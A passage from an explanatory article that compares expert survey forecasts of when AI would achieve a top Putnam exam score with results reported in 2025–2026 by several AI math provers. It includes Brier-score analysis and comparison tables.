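Levermore judged that AI had publicly met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the fixed-probabilities forecasts. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, which he later revised to 0.21 after changing his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining moves in computer games. A Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

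The Putnam milestone improved the score at that point because it was still unmet. Respondents had given it a 10% chance of being met within 15 years, and Levermore rounded lower probabilities up to 10%, so it contributed (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01. With the milestone met, the same 10% contributes (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81.

He also tested making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter. Both changes made the score worse, which he took as a slight reason to trust the experts on tasks still undecided and to distrust estimates that differed from theirs by more than a factor of 1.5. He warned that accuracy over a few years might not carry over to longer forecasts, and for the Putnam this warning proved more useful than the 1.5 rule.

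Alexander was impressed by the 2016 group but scathing about the 2022 group, who gave distant dates for several things AI had already done or was about to do. However, only the 2022 group came close on the Putnam.

### AI results on Putnam exams

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper about a language model trained to write proofs in ordinary prose and check them for errors. DeepSeek reported that the model scored 118 out of 120 on the December 2024 exam, solving 11 of the 12 problems completely and making minor errors on the other. The best human score on that exam was 90.

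A 28-point lead over the winner is large, but the test was easier than the real contest in two ways. Solutions to the 2024 exam had been online for almost a year, so the model could have seen some of them in training. It also had a lot of computing power to generate, check and revise many attempts at each problem. The Putnam's own graders did not score its solutions, though they would have had to reject about three complete ones to erase the lead.

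The December 2025 exam gave a cleaner test, because developers could run their systems on problems that had only just appeared. Three groups reported results, all with proofs in Lean:

- **AxiomProver**, from the startup Axiom, had solved eight problems when the students' exam ended and nine by noon the next day. It later solved the other three.
- **Seed-Prover 1.5**, from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, solved 11 problems within nine hours.
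- **Numina-Lean-Agent**, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, solved all 12, according to a paper from January 2026.

Checking proofs in Lean leaves little room for lenient grading, though a formal statement may not match the original problem exactly. AxiomProver also produced its first nine solutions before Monday night, when Kedlaya usually starts posting solutions in his archive.

At 10 points per problem, 11 solutions are worth 110. That would have won in 2015 or 2017, but not in 2016, when the top score was 114. Solving all 12 earns the maximum of 120, which no contestant can beat.

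### When AI met the milestone

The date depends on how strictly one reads the item, but not by much:

| Reading | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any Putnam exam, with no time limit | DeepSeekMath-V2, 118 points in prose | By November 2025 |
| A new exam, with no time limit | 11 and then all 12 problems in Lean | December 2025 to January 2026 |
| A new exam in six hours, in prose, marked to the Putnam standard | None of these results meets every condition | Probably feasible by about the same time |

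The second reading is probably the fairest, because comparing the system with human entrants suggests that it should face problems it has not seen, and the survey item does not include the other conditions.

AxiomProver's eight problems solved during the exam are the closest of the four results to meeting the strictest reading. They are worth 80 points, and a student needed 82 to become a Fellow in 2017, so the score would have been near the cutoff in a typical year but not clearly above it. The proofs were also in Lean rather than prose. However, there is good indirect evidence that neither the time limit nor writing in prose was a real barrier. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in prose within the time limit, and the contest's own coordinators marked them. The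 Putnam covers more advanced material, but DeepSeek's result suggests that this was not much of an obstacle by November.

A perfect score would be a harder target than the survey's, since winners usually fall short of one. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *When will AI be capable of getting a perfect score* had an estimate of August 31, 2027 from 50 forecasters, with a range from June 2026 to December 2031. The Lean provers have already solved every problem on an exam, so the remaining step is to do it under conditions closer to the students'.

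These dates are all of demonstrations, but the survey asked when tasks would become feasible, which comes earlier. Levermore therefore treated a task as feasible up to a year before a public success. By that rule, the Putnam milestone could have been feasible as early as the end of 2024.

### The outcome against the 2016 answers

The December 2025 results came about nine and a half years after the survey. The published forecast was 33.8 years, or about three and a half times as long.

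The respondents thought an early date was possible but very unlikely. The median answer on the fixed-years form was a 5% chance within ten years, a period that ended in May and June 2026. AI met the milestone about six months before then. The fixed-probabilities group did not expect a 10% chance until 2031. The mixture of two gamma curves used earlier to approximate the aggregate forecast gives a probability of about 4% before December 2025. The real aggregate was probably somewhat higher, because a few very early forecasts can raise the average substantially at early dates.

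The later groups were closer, though they also had less far to look ahead:

| Survey | Even odds | Compared with December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, aggregate forecast | 2050 | About 24 years too late |
| 2019, fixed-probabilities median | 2032 | About 6 years too late |
| 2022, fixed-probabilities median | 2027 | About a year and a half too late |
| 2023, aggregate forecast | By 2033 | At most about 8 years too late |

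The 2019 respondents were forecasting a public achievement, so their forecasts can be compared directly with the demonstrations. At least three-quarters of those given the fixed-probabilities form gave a date for a 50% chance that was later than the actual date.

The other mathematics item, proving publishable theorems, had an even later forecast in 2016, about 2059. Respondents to the 2023 survey moved that forecast up to 2045 and gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. The Putnam results do not show whether AI has reached the publishable-theorems milestone, because that also requires AI to choose the theorems it proves.
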